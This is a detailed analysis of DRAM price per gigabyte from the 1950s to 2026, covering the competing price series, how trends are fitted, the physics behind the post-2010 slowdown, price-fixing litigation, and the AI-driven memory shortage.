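# DRAM price per gigabyte: the long decline, the slowdown since 2010, and what it means for AI compute forecasts

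## What DRAM is and which price series to use

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers, where a processor keeps the programs and data currently in use. Phones, laptops, servers and graphics cards all contain it. For decades it was a standard example of a technology that kept getting cheaper. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, a 2020 analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that the price fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, though much more slowly after 2010. In 2025 and 2026 the price rose steeply.

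The trend matters to anyone who forecasts how much computing power AI developers can afford. AI chips carry a stacked form of DRAM, which is now their largest component cost. A language model must also read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from that memory for each token (fragment of text) it produces. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that memory, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed of this process. Forecasters therefore need a memory price, but "the price of DRAM" can mean half a dozen different numbers.

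### The cell and the package

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell that consists of one transistor and one capacitor. The charge on the capacitor represents a 1 or a 0. The transistor is a switch that connects the capacitor to a shared wire, the bit line, whenever the computer reads or writes that bit. Robert Dennard described the arrangement in a patent he filed in 1967. Its weakness is that the charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. This refresh is the "dynamic" in the name. (Static RAM, the main alternative, needs no refresh but takes several transistors per bit.)

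The capacitor is hard to shrink, for reasons that Woo, Elsasser and Song (2025), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, a tutorial by engineers from Rambus and Samsung, set out. During a read the capacitor shares its charge with the bit line, which has several times its capacitance. The signal that reaches the sensing amplifier is

(V_cell − V_line) / (1 + C_line / C_cell),

which works out at about a fifth to a tenth of the original voltage difference. A smaller capacitor gives a weaker signal, and the amplifier's own error is already a few tens of millivolts. It also holds less charge to lose before the next refresh. Manufacturers made memory cheaper for decades by fitting more cells onto each wafer, the silicon disc on which they make many chips at once, and the capacitor is one of the places where that gets difficult.

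Every type of DRAM uses this same cell, but the types differ in their interface circuits and packaging. DDR memory, the standard DRAM of PCs and servers (in generations from DDR to DDR5), comes as chips on a small board that plugs into a socket. Phones and graphics cards have their own variants. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits on a base die beside the processor, and a silicon layer underneath carries the dense wiring between the two. Ma and Patterson give ballpark bandwidths of 51 gigabytes a second for a 64 GB DDR5 module and 1,638 for a 48 GB stack of HBM4, which is 32 times as much. HBM is also harder and more expensive to make. A price series for DDR modules therefore covers the same kind of cell that an AI chip uses, but leaves out the cost of HBM's stacking and packaging.

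### Retail, spot and contract prices, and cost

Consumers pay the retail price for a module. Large buyers such as PC makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with the manufacturers, and traders pay the spot price for loose chips delivered immediately. These prices can differ considerably at the same time. In late October of one of the DDR3 years, Tom's Hardware's *DRAM Prices Continue to Trend Downward* reported a contract price just under $16 for a 4 GB module, or about $4 per gigabyte. Spot prices for 4-gigabit chips, which hold half a gigabyte each, ranged from $1.75 to $2.65, or $3.50 to $5.30 per gigabyte. Some 2-gigabit chips sold for the equivalent of $3.20 per gigabyte.

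Spot prices are useful for spotting a turn in the market early. DRAMeXchange, the price service of the research firm TrendForce, updates them three times a day, and they typically move before contract prices do, according to Tech4Gamers' *RAM And NAND Prices Continue To Fall In Spot Market*. Data center builders buy memory on contract, so spot prices are a poor guide to their costs and contract prices would be the natural choice. But TrendForce sells contract prices to members in monthly reports such as *Server DIMM Price Oct. 2022* (2022), so most outsiders see only the figures that reach the press. Retail price data is free and goes back furthest, so nearly every long chart of memory prices uses it.

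Cost per bit is what a manufacturer spends to make one bit, and the market price can stay above or below it for a long time. The Tom's Hardware report included an estimate that prices that October were already below production cost. In 2026, prices were above cost. *The Kernel's Write* (2026), a paper on cheaper alternatives to DRAM in servers, describes a cost per bit that has been flat for over a decade and attributes this to the limits on shrinking the capacitor. It also reports that module prices roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. On that account, a price series from the 2020s reflects both stalled technology and a very tight market.

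Cost is therefore a better measure than price of whether the technology is still improving, if good cost figures exist. Public cost data is limited. Semiconductor Technology from A to Z's *Capacity of dynamic RAM (bit) per euro* has a series that starts in 1971 and uses data from VLSI Research up to 2000. Its values for 2003 to 2018 come from a 2004 industry roadmap, so the figures for the slowdown years are forecasts made before the slowdown happened.

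### McCallum's list and what descends from it

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest price record, with prices from 1957 on. His website has gone offline, but Ma and Patterson reprint the list as an appendix. Each row has a date, a seller, a capacity and a price in nominal dollars (not adjusted for inflation). Most rows from the 1980s and early 1990s come from advertisements in the magazine *BYTE*.

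McCallum's price for January 1990 is $106,375 per gigabyte, based on an 8 MB expansion card that a shop called Unitex sold for $851. His note breaks this down into $149 for the card and $9.75 for each of 72 chips, so more than a sixth of the recorded memory price was for the circuit board. In October 1990 he switched from such cards to plain memory modules, and the recorded price fell from $71,500 to $59,000 in a month. Without the card, the September figure would have been $54,000, so the apparent 17% drop came from the change of product.

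Some of the monthly rows repeat the same observation. The ten rows from July 1988 to April 1989 all list the same seller, the same card and the same price of $504,833. Fitting a curve to the raw list counts that price ten times.

McCallum also looked for low prices. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) quotes him describing his companion list of disk drives as in general the cheapest he could find at the time. The cheapest listing shows the best available deal, but an average is better for a budget. The difference can be large. Around 1980, Digital Equipment charged about $10,000 per megabyte for memory in its VAX 11/780 minicomputer, according to Linux Magazine's *How much money for memory?*, while McCallum's row for January 1980 works out at $6,480.

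The market research firm Objective Analysis has a series of average prices covering 1991 to 2019. AI Impacts read the values off a published graph with a digitizing tool, converted them and McCallum's prices to 2020 dollars, and found that the two series appeared to line up. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because AI Impacts did not know where Objective Analysis got its data and warned that the two series might share sources, or that one might draw on the other. The comparison chart is also logarithmic and covers about eleven powers of ten, so a gap like the one between Digital's price and McCallum's is barely visible on it.

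Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) uses McCallum's data, so it is not an independent source. It gives one value per year from 1957 to 2023, in constant 2020 dollars per terabyte. Users don't have to adjust it for inflation, but yearly values blur the short booms and busts.

The most complete file now is Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices*, which David Shim compiles at Stanford University. It uses McCallum's prices up to mid-2024, then the price of the cheapest new consumer module on Amazon each month. The downloadable file has columns for the listing behind each value, its capacity and, from about 1990, its DRAM generation. McCallum counted in binary megabytes, but the file converts to gigabytes by multiplying by 1,000 instead of 1,024, so the values in his rows are about 2.4% lower than price divided by capacity. That difference equals less than three weeks of decline at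 the long-run rate, too little to matter in a long-run fit, but it creates a small artificial step in mid-2024, where the Amazon prices begin.

Using the cheapest listing is a bigger problem. The cheapest module on sale often belongs to an old generation that sellers are clearing out, according to Shim's caveats, reproduced in traeai's *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*. Readers in vga1's Hacker News thread, *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, found that the latest points on the main DRAM line were for DDR3, two generations behind, and that one point from 2025 was a single 2 GB stick. The line stood at $5.375 per gigabyte in February 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) put current DDR5 at $12 to $13 that year. The prices are from different months, so old stock may not explain the whole gap, but a forecaster who used the main line would badly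 understate what a new machine's memory cost.

The same readers argued about inflation. In February 2026, the nominal price was 45% higher than the chart's 2012 low of $3.70. Consumer prices rose by roughly 40% in between, so the two prices were about equal in constant dollars. Adjusting for inflation matters little over longer periods, because US consumer prices about tripled from 1980 to 2020 while memory became millions of times cheaper. For any claim about the years since 2010, constant dollars are the safer choice.

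None of this gives a price for HBM. Manufacturers sell it to AI chip makers under confidential contracts, and it has no public spot market, so the HBM figures in the Stanford file are occasional estimates by the analysis firms TrendForce and SemiAnalysis.

The Stanford file is the best starting point for a long-run trend, provided the user adjusts for inflation and, for recent years, follows one DRAM generation at a time instead of the cheapest line. For the cost of AI hardware in a given year, contract prices reported secondhand or analysts' estimates are more accurate, despite their gaps.

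### Where the DRAM record begins

McCallum's list covers the history of computer memory, and its early rows are not DRAM. The first, from 1957, is a transistor circuit at $411 billion per gigabyte. A vacuum-tube circuit follows in 1959, and the entries from 1960 to 1973 are magnetic-core memory, which stored bits in tiny magnetized rings. The first row labeled DRAM is a 4 KB board for the Altair 8800, a hobbyist computer, in April 1975. The next five rows, from October 1975 to August 1976, are static RAM boards. The entries for 1977 and 1978 don't specify the type of memory, and give at most the board's format. A DRAM trend from this list should start no earlier than 1977. AI Impacts' long-run rate starts in 1957, so it partly reflects the prices of vacuum tubes and magnetic cores.

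DRAM was on sale well before it appears in McCallum's series. Intel introduced the 1103, a 1-kilobit chip that most histories treat as the first commercial DRAM, in October 1970. Some sources give 1973 instead, which may be the date of a later chip. The survey of datasheets in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) lists the Intel 1103 under 1970 and Mostek's 4-kilobit MK4096 under 1973. *DRAM Pricing*, a paper from the chip company Tezzaron, puts the price of the first 1-kilobit chip at $10. A gigabyte would have taken 8.4 million of these chips, at a total price of about $84 million. McCallum's 1970 entry is $734 million per gigabyte, but it is for core memory in an IBM mainframe, so a chart that treats it as DRAM starts almost nine times too high.

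### Prices by decade

The table gives nominal prices. The rows for 1975, 1980 and 1990 are McCallum's, and the others use other dated sources as substitutes for the Stanford or Our World in Data files. The 1997 figure is the memory price in a database benchmark that *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* cites. The 2009 figure comes from DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a running list on a university course page that gives rounded prices without specifying a module. The 2019 figure is a spot-market low that the blogger ksec reports in *DRAM Prices Hit Historic Low*. The price then stayed above $3 until mid-2022.

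| Date | Price per GB | What the price is for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about $84 million | bare 1-kilobit chips | Tezzaron |
| April 1975 | $67.6 million | 4 KB hobbyist board | McCallum, in Ma and Patterson |
| January 1980 | $6.48 million | 64 KB of memory | McCallum, in Ma and Patterson |
| January 1990 | $106,375 | 8 MB expansion card | McCallum, in Ma and Patterson |
| March 1997 | about $13,000 | server memory | *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* |
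| December 2009 | about $22 | main memory, type not given | DigiPen |
| November 2019 | about $2.60 | spot market | ksec |

These rows show the scale of the decline, but they are too mixed to fit a trend to. For instance, chips seem to have hardly become cheaper between 1970 and 1975, because the 1970 price is for bare chips and the 1975 price is for a finished board. The month matters even within one source. DigiPen's figure rose from $22 in December 2009 to $30 in April 2010, so the fall to November 2019 is about 8-fold from the first date and almost 12-fold from the second.

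## Fitting the rate of decline and testing the slowdown since 2010

A price that falls by the same percentage every year traces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. To measure the trend, a forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each price and fits a line by least squares:

ln P = a + b·t

P is the price, t is the date in years and b is the slope. The annual fall is r = 1 − e^b, and the time the price takes to fall tenfold is

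ln 10 / −ln(1 − r).

At a decline of 36% a year, the price falls tenfold in 2.303 / 0.446, or about 5 years. At 15% a year, it takes 2.303 / 0.163, or about 14 years. The line has to be fitted to the logarithm of price because, in raw dollars, the million-dollar prices of the 1970s would determine the fit and every price since 1990 would be close to zero by comparison.

### AI Impacts' two rates

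Asya Bergal made the standard estimate for AI Impacts in April 2020. She fitted an exponential trend to each of her two series (in 2020 dollars), first over the whole period and then from 2010 onwards.

| Series | Whole period | Tenfold drop | From 2010 | Tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, 1957–2018 | 36% a year | 5.1 years | 15% a year | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | 33% a year | 5.8 years | 12% a year | 18.5 years |

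The 36% average includes both the slow years after 2010 and the years before DRAM existed, and their effects roughly cancel out. The price per gigabyte fell by about 37% a year in constant dollars from McCallum's $6.48 million in January 1980 to DigiPen's $22 in December 2009.

Starting the second fit in 2010 is harder to defend, because 2010 was a price peak. DigiPen's figure was still $30 in July 2010, then fell to $15 that December and $4.25 in May 2012. A fit that starts in 2010 therefore includes an 86% fall in its first two years, which accounts for much of the decline it measures, even though the overall rate is slow.

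### Is the slowdown real?

The textbook test for a slowdown adds a term to the regression that lets the slope change in a chosen year, and checks whether the change is larger than chance would produce. Two of its assumptions fail here. Analysts chose 2010 after looking at the chart, which makes a break look more significant than it is. High prices also come in runs of a year or more, so twelve monthly prices contain much less information than twelve independent ones.

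A cruder check avoids both problems. Starting from $22 in December 2009, before the peak, a fall of 36% a year would have brought the price to about 10 cents by September 2022, in that month's dollars. DigiPen's price was $3.15, about 30 times higher, even though memory was cheap at the time. Choosing a different start month within the 2010 cycle would not close that gap.

The decline had stalled before. In McCallum's list, as Ma and Patterson reprint it, the price was $189,500 per gigabyte in May 1986 and still $188,250 in September 1989, after which the fast decline resumed. But that pause lasted a little over three years, while the recent slowdown had lasted more than a decade before the shortage began. The slowdown is real, though its size is much less certain.

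### Adding the years after 2019

If the price had fallen 15% a year, the 2026 price would be about 7% of the 2010 price. Starting from DigiPen's $30 in mid-2010, that is roughly $3.40 per gigabyte in 2026 dollars. The cheapest 32 GB of DDR5 that Tom's Hardware found in 2026 cost $379, or $11.84 per gigabyte, which is about a quarter of the 2010 price after inflation. The site's recommended gaming kit, which had once fallen to $100, cost $599.99 in August 2026, or $18.75 per gigabyte.

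Which past year matches this price level depends on the price series and on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. TechSpot (2026) reported on charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that put memory back at 2007 prices in nominal dollars. On DigiPen's list, memory cost $70 per gigabyte in November 2007 and $20 to $26 during 2008. The listed price fell past $12 between April 2011 and April 2012, and it was back at $12.50 in April 2018. That 2018 price is about $16.50 in 2026 dollars, so on this list memory was more expensive in real terms in 2018 than in the summer of 2026. A series of cheapest offers would have fallen past $12 earlier, which may explain some of the difference between the two series.

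The table below shows how the newer prices change the fitted rate. It uses the average of DigiPen's entries for each year up to 2022, converted to constant dollars. For 2023 it uses $3.10, based on PC Gamer's *PC memory market went down the pan in 2022 like everything else*, which found 32 GB of DDR5 for under $100 after that year's slump. The 2026 value is the $11.84 from Tom's Hardware, and 2024 and 2025 are missing.

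| First year of the fit | Ends 2019 | Ends 2023 | Ends 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 13% a year | 13% a year | 10% a year |
| 2010 | 11% a year | 12% a year | 8% a year |
| 2012 | 1% a year | 9% a year | 5% a year |

Fits that start in 2010 and end before the shortage give rates of decline close to AI Impacts' 12% for Objective Analysis, though the data are different. Moving the start from 2010 to 2012 cuts the rate for the 2010s from 11% to 1%, because prices were low in 2012 and high in 2014 and 2018, which makes the fitted line almost flat. Adding a single price from 2026 lowers the rate by about four percentage points in the other fits that start in 2010 or 2012. In a least-squares fit, a point's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance from the middle of the period, so the first and last years matter most, and here those years are a peak and a shortage.

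The usual 95% interval for the fit from 2010 to 2019 is about 0% to 20% a year, and the true interval is wider because high prices come in runs. "15% a year since 2010" is therefore too precise, but every rate in the table is still far below 36%.

The fitted rate depends as much on the kind of price as on the dates. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that TrendForce's average contract price for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, reached $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its June 2016 level. That implies a 2016 price of about $2.90 and an average increase of about 24% a year over the decade. The series comes from the leading price service, but it exaggerates what a buyer of current memory paid, because DDR4 is an outgoing generation and its price had risen above that of some newer DDR5.

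The fits that end in 2023 are the best of these for estimating the trend before the shortage, because a fit that ends in 2026 mixes the long-run trend with a shortage of unknown length. The 2023 fits suggest that prices fell by roughly 10% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold drop in about 22 years.

### How flat was it before the shortage?

Published descriptions of the same years range from a substantial fall to no fall at all. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts the decline at one order of magnitude over the previous decade, half the earlier speed. A tenfold fall over ten years is about 21% a year. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAM's cost per byte as flat for over a decade, and *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 years of stagnation. *The Kernel's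 Write* also describes a plateau. These last three papers are not independent, because Philip Levis of Stanford co-wrote all of them and the two from 2025 have four authors in common.

DigiPen's list can support either side of the argument over a slowdown, depending on the dates chosen. The price fell from $30 in July 2010 to $3.15 in September 2022, nearly a tenfold drop in twelve years. But between May 2012 and January 2022, it went only from $4.25 to $4.15 in nominal dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is still a fall of about 2% or 3% a year.

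Spot prices make the decline look steeper if the series ends at a low point. The spot price fell to $1.30 by early 2023, half its November 2019 low, according to ksec, who noted that many of these prices were below cost. A trend fitted to spot prices that winter would have shown DRAM getting cheaper fairly quickly again.

SemiAnalysis's figure of a tenfold price decline over a decade is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same article. Patel and colleagues report that the price of 16-gigabit chips was around $3 per gigabyte when they became widely available eight years earlier, rose to almost $5, and then fell back to the $3 range. By that account, there was no net nominal decline over eight of the ten years. The tenfold figure probably describes a drop from a peak to a trough.

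The Stanford claim is too strong if it refers to prices over 15 years, because memory still cost $30 per gigabyte in 2010. It fits better for a period that starts in 2012. The claim may also be right about manufacturing cost, but too little cost data is public to check. The physical evidence at least explains why manufacturing cost would no longer be falling quickly.

### Why smaller cells stopped being much cheaper

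The cost of a bit is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of working bits on it. For decades, each new manufacturing process increased the number of bits on a wafer by much more than it increased the wafer's cost. Newer processes bring smaller gains in bits per wafer and larger increases in wafer cost.

In *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, Jeongdong Choe of the chip analysis firm TechInsights uses a "shrink factor", the feature size of a new process divided by that of the previous one, to track the number of extra bits. Micron's factor was between 0.75 and 0.85 for many years, then rose to 0.92 with the 1z process. Samsung and SK Hynix were above 0.92 at that stage, and Choe expected factors over 0.9 for the next three processes (1a, 1b and 1c).

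Cell area depends on the square of the feature size. If a new process multiplies the feature size by 0.8, each cell takes up 64% of the old area and a wafer fits 56% more of them. If the wafer costs the same, each bit becomes 36% cheaper. With a factor of 0.92, each cell takes up 85% of the old area, a wafer fits 18% more cells, and the saving is only 15%. A new process arrives every 1.5 to 2 years, according to Jim Handy of Objective Analysis in a Semiconductor Engineering article, so 15% per process is about 8% to 11% a year. An 18% increase in wafer cost would cancel the saving.

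Wafers cost more to process, and the capacitor is a large part of the reason. It is now a hole about 1,000 nanometers deep and a few tens of nanometers wide, lined with thin films. Patel and colleagues put its depth-to-width ratio close to 100:1, while Semiconductor Engineering quoted up to 30:1 at the time of the 1z process. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the geometry explains why the ratio keeps rising. Capacitance depends on the area of the walls, which is proportional to width times depth. If each new process shrinks the width by 8%, the hole has to become about 9% deeper to hold the same charge, so the ratio rises by 18%.

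Manufacturers can avoid some of this by using a thinner insulating film or one that stores more charge for its thickness. Choe reports that they have already thinned the film to 6 or 7 nanometers. Thinning it further increases leakage. Capacitance has still fallen, to below 10 femtofarads per cell at 1z and 1a. Choe expected it to drop to 5 or 6 at 1c without better films, while manufacturers wanted to keep it above 6 or 7.

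A freshly written cell at that level holds only about 40,000 electrons, so it puts a weak signal on the bit line. The sense amplifier that detects this signal at the end of the line also has to shrink to fit the closer spacing of the lines. Smaller amplifiers vary more from one to the next and leak more, so detection gets worse as the signal weakens. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on hardware for language models, adds that the cell's resistance rises as it shrinks, which also makes reading slower and less reliable.

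Each of these problems adds manufacturing steps or slows them down. A deeper hole needs a thicker protective mask to survive the etching, and a thicker mask is harder to pattern precisely. Then several films a few nanometers thick must cover the whole inside of the hole without a defect. Samsung at 1z and SK Hynix at 1a introduced extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print finer patterns but requires extremely expensive machines. Patel and colleagues found that it did not increase density much. Dayo and colleagues identify the etching of the capacitor and the complicated transistor that limits leakage as the main constraint, and conclude that newer processes shrink cells without making each one cheaper.

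### How much density has slowed

At its fastest, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, which is about 100-fold in a decade. Patel and colleagues estimate that density only doubled in the decade to 2024. Other measures show a milder slowdown.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per area of silicon | about 100x per decade | about 2x per decade | Patel and colleagues |
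| Capacity of the largest common die | 4x in 3 to 6 years | 4x in over 10 years, from 2014 | Ma and Patterson |
| Capacity per chip in datasheets | doubling every 2.0 years, 1970–2000 | doubling every 2.5 years, 2000–2020 | *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship* |

The datasheet figures come from *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*, which surveys 58 chips from 19 manufacturers. It gives capacity growth exponents of 0.341 per year before 2000 and 0.278 per year after, which convert to the doubling times in the table. The paper describes a marked slowdown since 2010, but its second exponent averages the fast 2000s with the slow 2010s and so understates the recent slowdown. Capacity can also grow because a manufacturer makes a bigger chip, which does not lower the cost per bit.

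The estimate of 2x per decade may be too pessimistic for the newest processes. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* calculates that a 1c wafer can deliver roughly 70% more bits than a 1a wafer with the same yield (the share of chips that work). These processes are two steps apart, so if each step takes two years, bits per wafer double in a little over five years. At equal yields, this lowers the cost per bit only if a 1c wafer costs less than 70% more than a 1a wafer.

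### Vertical transistors and 3D DRAM

The next change is to the cell layout. Engineers express cell area in multiples of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can make. DRAM moved from 8F² to 6F² in 2007 and has stayed there. A 4F² cell needs a transistor whose current flows vertically, placed beneath the capacitor so that the two share one footprint.

Patel and colleagues put the theoretical gain from 4F² at 30%, but shrinking cells to two-thirds their size would fit 50% more in the same area. The real gain is smaller because amplifiers and other circuits also take up space. Even the full 50% would be a one-time gain, because 4F² is the most compact layout for a single layer of cells. It would equal less than a year of progress at the old pace, or almost six years at 2x per decade.

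3D DRAM would build many layers of cells inside one chip, whereas HBM stacks finished single-layer chips. Flash memory made a similar change in the 2010s, which let density grow by adding layers instead of shrinking features. 3D DRAM is the most plausible way to return to a fast price decline, but only if an extra layer costs much less than an extra wafer. Dayo and colleagues note that the cost of 3D DRAM is unknown and see no roadmap for a significant reduction in cost per byte within five years. *The Kernel's Write* predicts that vertical transistors and 3D DRAM could both raise density without lowering the cost per bit, because of the capacitor.

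Neither has replaced the old design. The 1c process was in mass production by August 2026, according to *NOVA*, and processes of this class still use the 6F² cell layout. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, demonstrated an 18-nanometer chip with vertical transistors and a 4F² layout in late 2023, but Patel and colleagues read this as a sign that the company was struggling to shrink its features. Choe expects new kinds of cell around 2028 or later, including one with two transistors and no capacitor.

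Experts have been wrong about the end of DRAM scaling before. Handy recalled in the Semiconductor Engineering article that an industry roadmap had once named 90 nanometers as the last DRAM process, but manufacturers later reached 16. Manufacturers may well keep shrinking cells this time too. But a forecast of a return to 36% annual declines depends on bits becoming cheaper to make as well as smaller, and no public cost data in 2026 showed that either new design would achieve this.

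## Separating the trend from shortages, gluts and price-fixing

The cost of making a bit changes slowly, but the price of a bit can triple within a year or halve in the next slump. Most of these swings come from the economics of DRAM factories. Manufacturers also fixed prices illegally around 2000, and plaintiffs in the United States allege that they are doing it again.

### Why prices swing

A DRAM factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, then needs more time before most of its chips work. By then the owner has spent most of the money, so it makes sense to keep processing wafers as long as the price covers the running costs. A DDR5 module from Samsung also does the same job as one from Micron, so a manufacturer that cuts output alone during a glut loses sales and helps its rivals. In a shortage, the factories are already full, and no one can add much output until new ones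 open.

Manufacturers eventually cut production when demand weakens. SemiAnalysis estimates that factories run at about 95% of capacity in the strongest booms and as little as 50% in the worst slumps. But companies continue moving to newer processes during slumps, so the number of bits they make can keep growing well into a downturn.

Density growth used to shorten shortages. If conventional DRAM lost 18% of its wafers to another product when density was doubling every 18 months, the remaining wafers would make up the loss in about five months. If density takes a decade to double, that would take almost three years, unless someone builds more factories. Price increases also take longer to reverse when the long-term decline is slower. A 50% increase cancels about one year of progress when prices fall 36% a year, and almost four years when they fall 10% a year.

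### Earlier booms and busts

The boom of 1993 to 1995 began when Windows' graphical interface raised the memory in a typical PC from 1 or 2 MB to between 4 and 8 MB. PC sales were also growing quickly, and manufacturers had invested little after a slump in the late 1980s. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading suppliers' gross margins rose well above 50%, and companies responded by planning about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996 alone. Prices then fell by more than 60%.

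The 2010 peak, where many fits of the slowdown begin, followed the same pattern. Companies had cut investment during the financial crisis, just before smartphones and cloud data centers raised demand. SemiAnalysis reports that the contract price of "2Gb" DDR3 fell from about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 to $25 that November. This must be the price of a 2-gigabyte module, because a 2-gigabit chip at $46.50 would cost $186 per gigabyte, about six times the retail price.

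Servers drove the next big boom. In July 2017 the research firm IC Insights reported that DRAM prices had risen 111% in a year, according to Mott's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*. Profits reached a record in late 2018. By then manufacturers were adding capacity, and cloud companies soon slowed their purchases to use up their stocks, so prices slumped in 2019. Prices rose again during the pandemic, when customers ordered two or three times what they needed to be sure of getting some, then slumped in 2022.

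Past booms of this kind typically peaked and turned within one or two years.

### From twenty manufacturers to three

Each bust drove out weaker companies. Those with high costs ran short of cash, could not pay for the next manufacturing process, and fell further behind. About 20 significant suppliers competed in the mid-1990s, and SemiAnalysis counts three or four in 2026.

Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Their combined share was 87%, down from the 91% or more that plaintiffs cite for a year earlier. The Taiwanese companies Nanya, Winbond and PSMC had about 3% between them. Most of the remaining 10%, worth about $19 billion a quarter, probably belongs to CXMT, a Chinese company that was founded in 2016 and began volume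 production in 2019. CXMT is the main newcomer since the industry consolidated, and if this estimate is right, its revenue is already about half of Micron's.

### Price-fixing: what is proved

The US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation into DRAM price-fixing in June 2002. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty to having fixed prices from 1998 to 2002, as TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Samsung paid $300 million and Hynix $185 million. Infineon of Germany paid $160 million, according to Mondaq's *$300 million fine in computer chip conspiracy*, and Elpida of Japan paid $84 million. The conspirators quoted customers the agreed prices and exchanged sales information to check that everyone complied.

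Fines on companies and individuals totaled more than $730 million, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Micron avoided charges by cooperating. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty, although one of its sales managers did plead guilty to obstructing the investigation. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers more than €331 million for a cartel over the same years. Micron again avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel.

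This proven cartel hardly affects the long-run trend. A hypothetical 50% overcharge lasting four years would change the annual rate of decline fitted to 1980–2009 by about 0.3 percentage points, because the cartel years are fairly close to the middle of the period. An overcharge at the end of a short series matters more. If collusion raised the 2026 price by 50%, the fitted annual rate of decline since 2010 would be about one percentage point lower.

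### Why parallel cuts are not proof

When a market has only a few manufacturers, they can restrain output without communicating. Suppose each 1% of extra supply lowers the market price by 2%. A manufacturer with a 5% share that makes 10% more chips adds 0.5% to total supply. The price falls by 1%, and the manufacturer's revenue rises by about 9%. If instead Samsung, with a 38% share, made 10% more chips, it would add 3.8% to supply and lower the price by 7.6%. Its revenue would rise by less than 2%, which may not cover the cost of the extra wafers. Samsung therefore has much less reason to expand than a small rival would, even without an agreement to limit output.

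This conduct, known as conscious parallelism, is legal under US law. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore allege "plus factors", additional facts that suggest there was one.

The suits over the 2016 to 2018 price rise failed on this point. Hagens Berman, the law firm that had won a $345 million settlement over the earlier cartel, sued in 2018, but a federal court in California dismissed the suit in 2020, according to Mott. The firm sued again in May 2021. That September another ruling dismissed claims against the three companies, and Daily Journal's *Chip manufacturers didn’t collude to fix prices, US judge rules* (2021) reported that the judge found a legal oligopoly. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld a dismissal in 2022, in a case known as DRAM II, and the full court refused to rehear it that May. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had signaled their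 output plans to each other on calls with financial analysts, according to O’Melveny's *Making History*, an account by Samsung's lawyers.

In these rulings, the courts found that the complaints did not make an agreement plausible enough for the cases to proceed, so the plaintiffs never got to search the companies' internal documents. The rulings therefore did not show that the companies acted independently.

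### The 2026 class action

Seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on June 25, 2026, in the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-06345). They allege that the companies have restricted the supply of conventional DRAM since late 2022, first by cutting production and later by moving capacity to HBM and abandoning DDR4. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged* (Vickers, September 2026) reports that the defendants called the complaint "essentially a repackaged version" of DRAM II.

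Judge Noël Wise disagreed and refused to dismiss the case on November 14. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) sets out her reasoning. She agreed with the companies that the move to HBM does not by itself suggest anything improper, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. She also gave no weight to meetings at trade conferences, and set aside the DDR3 allegations because Micron had kept making DDR3.

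Other allegations were harder to explain as independent decisions. All three companies decided within the same quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, which customers still used widely. Micron announced it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, despite record prices. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused long-term agreements with major buyers of conventional DRAM. In January 2026, all three companies allegedly began asking customers nearly identical questions about how they would use the memory. Wise thought these questionnaires strongly supported an inference of conspiracy, partly because they appeared years after the AI boom began.

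At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so her ruling is weak evidence that a cartel exists. The questionnaires look like the most important evidence to check. They might show coordination, but suppliers worried about customers hoarding scarce chips would also want to know what each order was for. The companies' answers to the complaint are due on December 7, 2026, and a case conference is set for January 12, 2027. A final outcome could take years, so the lawsuit is a poor reason to forecast lower prices in 2027.

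### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

AI data centers buy conventional DRAM for their servers and HBM for their AI chips, and both are made from the same supply of wafers. HBM used about 2% of those wafers until recently and should use 20% by the end of 2026, according to an essay by David Oks summarized in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026). A gigabyte of HBM takes more than three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of DDR or phone memory, because the vertical connections between its stacked dies take up space on each die and a fault in one die can ruin the whole stack.

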